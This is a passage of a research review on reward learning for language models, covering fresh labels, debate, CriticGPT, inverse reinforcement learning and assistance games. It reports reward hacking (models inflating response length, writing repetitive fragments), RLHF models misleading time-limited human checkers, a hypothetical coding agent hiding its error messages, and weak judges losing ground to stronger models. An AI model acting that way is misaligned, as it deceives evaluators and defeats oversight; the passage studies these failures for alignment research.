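There is less evidence from text on whether fresh labels stop a capable model from hacking its reward. Continuous labels had improved the summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote in 2019. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models roughly every week with judgments of the latest model's responses. People preferred the resulting model to one trained on the same amount of data without the updates. Both results suggest that fresh labels make a better model, but neither directly tests their effect on reward hacking.

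Fresh labels can correct a reward hack only if people notice it. A labeler can see that a Pong agent has stopped scoring, but a persuasive wrong answer may look like an improvement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming. Fresh labels from the same people would have rewarded many of those mistakes. Kenton and colleagues prefer debate to constantly updating the reward model for a similar reason. Unlike human labelers, a critic that is a copy of the model improves along with it.

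### Four smaller proposals

The agenda's suggestion of giving goals and feedback in natural language has worked well. Kenton and colleagues used an ordinary language model following written instructions as the judge, with no reward model fitted to human ratings of math solutions. Even without debate, this judge raised the other model's accuracy from a little below 67% to 72.6% before the hacking began.

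Existing data turned out to matter more than the agenda's estimate for annotating films suggested, because pretraining uses text without annotations. But pretraining doesn't replace feedback. McAleese and colleagues estimated that without their training on critiques, a model would need about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining to find as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

The fact-checking study is a direct success for uncertainty estimates. Its checker left the sentences it was least sure about to people, and overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The gain depended on the checker's confidence being fairly accurate. The study didn't test a model trained to exploit the checker, which might produce sentences that the checker is confidently wrong about.

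Adversarial training helped produce CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code and checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without this tampered code did far worse in automated tests. But people had to invent the bugs, which differ from the ones models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert more realistic bugs.

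### Is judging still easier than producing?

Recursive reward modeling assumes that people can evaluate work they couldn't have done themselves. The math experiment supports this most strongly. Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the held-out questions itself, but the verdicts it gave with a critic's help trained another model to solve 74.7%. A judge can therefore train a model to outperform it, at least on questions with a definite answer. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

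The same study also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw to a person, and the result was less encouraging. The researchers had the model write two answers, then measured how much the result improved when the choice between them was based on the model's own ratings or on its critiques. Ratings worked better, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing as models grew. A model could therefore have information about its mistakes that never reaches the person judging it.

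Unaided people are already less accurate than AI on some tasks. In the fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, about 13 points below the AI. They were recruited for general competence, not fact-checking skill, so experts might have done better. Leike and colleagues had expected yes-or-no questions like those in fact-checking to be hard to judge without an explanation, but explanations were part of the help that made these raters rely on the AI too much.

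*Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly concludes that it is hard to help judges who know that an AI is usually right. Adding more judges doesn't always solve this either. Carro and colleagues found that in groups of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In more varied groups, they gave up wrong answers more often.

The gap in ability between judge and model also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements from four kinds of contest, including debates and attempts to hide a backdoor in code. At a given gap, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but in all four contests its chance of success fell as the other side grew stronger.

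In an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

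## Have the methods that infer rewards from behavior worked on language models?

Researchers have also tried inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and assistance games on language models. The results are promising, but they come mostly from small models or simulated users.

### Learning a reward from written examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation step that usually comes before RLHF, is behavior cloning for text. Training raises the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it. During training those earlier tokens come from the example, but in use the model continues its own text. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, about 87% of its 200-token responses will contain at least one, and the examples may not show how to continue after a mistake.

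IRL tries to match the partial texts an expert tends to produce as well as the expert's next token. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote one IRL method as SFT with an extra term. For each token $x_t$, the loss is

$$-\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\,\big(\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}\big)^2$$

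Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the token, $V_t$ is its estimate of the value still to come at that point, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary SFT. The expression in the large brackets is the inferred reward for the token, up to a scale factor. Because the extra term keeps that reward small, an unlikely token has to come with a drop in the estimated value of the text. The choice of each token therefore depends partly on what comes after it.

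The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. It did slightly better than SFT at summarizing, translation and math, and produced more varied responses. The gains were larger with fewer examples or longer responses, as one would expect if the method reduces the harm from accumulated errors. On the largest model, each training update took about 31% longer than with SFT.

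An older IRL method, which trains a second network to tell the model's text from the expert's, was much harder to use. It worked on one family of models only after ordinary SFT, and it was very difficult to keep stable on the other.

Letting the model practice on its own text made its responses more varied but barely improved their quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small gain in quality to a language model's inability to take back a token. A robot that drifts off course, by contrast, can learn to steer back.

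Practice did help recover a reward. On Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between the inferred reward and one measure of overlap with a reference summary was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for math, where the measure depends only on the final number. Rewards computed from an ordinary SFT model had correlations close to zero.

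Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, nevertheless found a useful reward inside SFT models. They prove that SFT is a special case of an IRL method, so it learns an implicit reward for every token. Training the models further on this reward, measured relative to a baseline, consistently improved how well they followed instructions. Imitation and IRL therefore differ partly in whether anyone extracts the reward and uses it.

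### A reward with eight inputs

An implicit reward is hard to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a deliberately simple reward instead. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: its length, its mix of five topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A classifier learns to tell expert responses from those of the model being trained. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an expert wrote it. PARED keeps retraining the classifier on the model's latest responses as the model improves.

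Despite the paper's title, the expert in the main experiment was GPT-5.1, which wrote separate examples for adults and children. The table shows how often, excluding ties, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
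| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the two quality scores | 73.8% | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED worked best here when added to SFT, although it also did well alone when there were few examples. Its lead over DPO is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison with maximizing the two quality scores is more informative, because PARED uses the same scores. The examples seem to have taught Qwen how much helpfulness and harmlessness to aim for, which worked better than maximizing both.

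The result didn't hold for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After supervised fine-tuning, PARED won 61.8% of comparisons with the original Gemma, while training directly on the scores won 75.9%.

PARED also reproduced the failure of the frozen reward models in Atari. When the researchers stopped retraining the classifier, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the examples averaged 532. The classifier had learned that experts write longer responses, so the model scored higher by writing longer ones. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's responses as more expert than the expert's own, and the win rate was 58.1% instead of 85.8%. Removing length from the classifier's eight inputs fixed most of the problem, raising the win rate to 83.7% even with the classifier frozen.

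Others have applied IRL to narrower goals. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers a reward for the steps in an expert's written reasoning and tests it on math, general knowledge and medical questions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used examples to learn a separate safety reward for each of seven categories of harm, then used those rewards in reinforcement learning.

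### Inferring what a trained model is after

Researchers can also use IRL with a language model as the demonstrator. An auditor could then try to infer what goal the model learned in training, without relying on the developer's description.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so the researchers knew the true reward. To recover it, they paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the original model, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic response higher. This is close to the 2017 method of learning from comparisons, except that the preferred response was the one from the trained model instead of one chosen by a person.

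In one of the paper's charts, the reward recovered from the larger model identifies toxic text with 88.5% accuracy, though the abstract gives a figure of up to 85%. The chart also shows it doing slightly better than the classifier that supplied the real reward. Beating the classifier is a bad sign for an audit, though it would be welcome in a toxicity filter, because it means the recovered reward differs from the real one. An auditor also needs to know the real reward's mistakes, because the model learned from them too. And choosing pairs by toxicity requires the auditor to suspect beforehand that toxicity is what matters.

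In theory, the identifiability problem is milder for language models than it was for Alice and her vase. Zeng and colleagues note that when a model gives one response to one prompt, comparisons can determine the reward uniquely once the reward of one reference response is known. But this assumes that the formula linking rewards to choices is correct and that there is enough data. An auditor has a limited sample of responses, describes them with a limited set of features, and can't be sure that training made the model follow its reward closely.

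An auditor with access to the probabilities from both the trained model and its reference model could avoid some of the guesswork. If training reached the best possible policy, the formula behind DPO converts those probabilities into a score for any response, but the scores don't provide a general description of the model's goals.

*Learning from Failures* tries to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of responses that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requiring a wider gap between their rewards. In the table, a higher ranking score means the reward better distinguishes good responses from bad ones, and a lower distance means it is closer to the true reward. All results are for a model with 410 million parameters.

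| Method | Ranking score | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Focus on failures the method finds itself | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Focus on failures found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

In the paper's table, the version that finds its own failures is the best classifier but is further from the true reward than standard IRL, although the text says it comes closest. The version that did get closer used labels that a real auditor wouldn't have.

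The rewards were still useful for training. When the researchers used them to train a 360-million-parameter model again from the start, about 6% of its responses were toxic, compared with 9% when they used rewards from standard IRL and 4% when they used the true reward.

The paper also proves that requiring wider gaps leaves fewer possible rewards. But unless something limits the size of the reward, every ranking of responses that was possible before is still possible. For example, if the original pairs require a gap of 0.8 and the difficult ones now require 1.6, doubling every reward meets the new requirement without changing how the responses rank.

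Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a range of possible rewards instead of choosing one. They split the pairs into five rounds and start each round from the range left by the previous one. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on the average reward after the first round led to reward hacking, with the model avoiding toxic words by writing repetitive, off-topic fragments. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text stayed fluent.

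This is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't trust a reward inferred from too little data. It is weaker evidence that the final range contains the right answer, because a range can also narrow around a wrong one. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between their method's uncertainty about a response and how much that response differed from those in its data. But their reward is a weighted sum of features, and its uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the average response regardless of the data. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the method's design.

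They also tested helpfulness, a vaguer goal than avoiding toxicity. The recovered reward picked the trained model's response 72.5% of the time with a model of 1 billion parameters and 72.9% with one of 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. The much larger model hardly helped. An auditor would have little use for a description of a model's goals that is wrong about more than a quarter of its choices.

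### Assistants that have to find out what the user wants

Conversation suits assistance games because users often don't say everything they want, and an assistant can ask. But these games can't be solved exactly in open conversation, because there is no limit to what users might want.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) approximately solves an assistance game by assuming a fixed model of the human, as AssistanceZero later did in Minecraft. The assistant infers the person's goal from their words and actions.

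*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates how the user would answer if each guess were correct, and estimates how much better the assistant could do with that answer.

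Suppose Alice asks for an omelet recipe, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she avoids dairy. The right recipe is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and answering a question subtracts 0.1. Replying at once with a dairy-free recipe is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If she can also correct a wrong recipe, and doing so subtracts 0.1, replying at once is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96$, so the assistant should no longer ask.

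In tests with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer, while the other methods asked more often. In a household cooking task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%. This version of REVOIR needed no training and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked.

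Raising GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary reasoning effort didn't have the same effect. The model asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether to ask. REVOIR considers only one question ahead and was tested only with simulated users.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) adapt assistance games so that the user's goals can change. Someone may start with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. The system keeps a list of possible goals and has a language model compare them in pairs to decide which are likely. It then prompts a language model to choose an action based on those goals, rather than solving the game to find the best one, and the researchers make "no claims of optimality or convergence". They report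 that in shopping, household robotics and coding, tracking goals this way matched users' wishes better than relying on the conversation alone.

Other researchers train the assistant by trial and error with a simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a language model summarizes what the user wanted in a real conversation, and only the simulated user receives the summary. This has the structure of an assistance game, but uses reinforcement learning instead of explicit reasoning about goals. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that every version of this training improved an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, and that rewards from the simulated user worked better than rewards from a separate judge.

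As in Overcooked, an assistant trained with a poor model of the human can learn the wrong habits. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant learned to ask whether the user would like to add anything else, because the simulated user was so cooperative that it answered by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. This question earned a high reward but failed on harder tasks that needed precise questions, so the researchers had to make the simulated user stricter during training.

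### Users and raters who get things wrong

Most of these methods allow for human error only as random noise. Bou and colleagues, for example, use the Bradley–Terry formula to account for occasional inconsistencies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues went a little further by testing REVOIR with an inattentive simulated user, and they report that it still worked with an inaccurate model of the user.

Random noise is a poor model of the errors made by a rater who can see only part of what happened. Suppose a coding agent hides its error messages. A rater sees a clean log and estimates a 90% chance that the program works. She estimates 60% for another agent, whose log shows a warning. Given what she can see, she reasonably prefers the first agent. A standard reward model trained on her preference learns to reward clean logs.

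A learner that knew which messages she had seen could conclude that she wants a working program and judged it by the log. Jeon and colleagues' framework makes the same correction by specifying what each option stands for. But the learner would also need to know what she believed about the hidden part, and it can't infer that from her choices alone. Showing the rater more is probably still easier when that is possible, as with the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

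### Is an explicit reward still needed?

Companies disclose only part of how they train their leading models, so it isn't publicly known whether any laboratory uses IRL or assistance games on a deployed model. Wulfmeier and colleagues had access to Google DeepMind's models, but they report research experiments, not product training. SFT is a standard training step, so IRL is already common in the technical sense of Li and colleagues' proof, but SFT leaves no separate reward to inspect.

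Pretraining already teaches a model a great deal about what people want, which is one argument against adding a separate reward. REVOIR relies on this knowledge, since a language model supplies its guesses about the user, the simulated answers and the scores. Using a language model this way also weakens DeepMind's objection that someone has to specify how likely every possible goal is. In the new Overcooked kitchens, language models wrote programs that worked well with unfamiliar partners without fitting a reward to their behavior.

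*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the user's goal. The assistant is meant to write whatever is predictable and leave the real decisions to the person. It learns from the longest continuation of the person's code to which a language model assigns a total probability above a threshold. If each token has a probability of 95% and the threshold is 50%, the continuation is 13 tokens long. Routine code stays above the threshold for more tokens than code that involves an important design choice. The assistant doesn't need to know the goal because having the routine parts written helps people with many different goals.

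The main reply is that models may know a lot about what people want in general and still misjudge a particular user. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that language models settle on an interpretation early in a conversation and then fail to recover if it's wrong. REVOIR's advantage over ordinary reasoning also supports this reply, since both used the same underlying model. These results support tracking uncertainty about the user, but they don't show that training itself needs an explicit reward.

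In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that current methods, especially DPO, mix the goal into the model that pursues it, so developers can't correct the goal without retraining or reuse it in the next model. They propose learning a reward from expert data alone, without reference to any particular model, then having people and automated attackers search it for flaws and repair them. They report no language model experiments.

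PARED supports part of their case. Because its reward had named inputs, the researchers could trace the growth in response length to the weight on length. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further and infers rewards as code that people can read and check. Its tests used simulated robots, a gridworld and phone tasks, where success is easier to define than in conversation. PARED's helpfulness score, by contrast, comes from another language model, so its weight shows how much the score matters but not what it measures.

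PARED also shows the difficulty of keeping the reward separate from the model. Its eight-input reward worked well only while the researchers kept adjusting it to the model being trained. Malomgré and Simoens want to remove this kind of dependence by finding and repairing flaws in the reward before a model can exploit them. Looking at the weights once would have been enough to find the flaw with length, but a reward that covered everything people want from a conversation would require many more checks.
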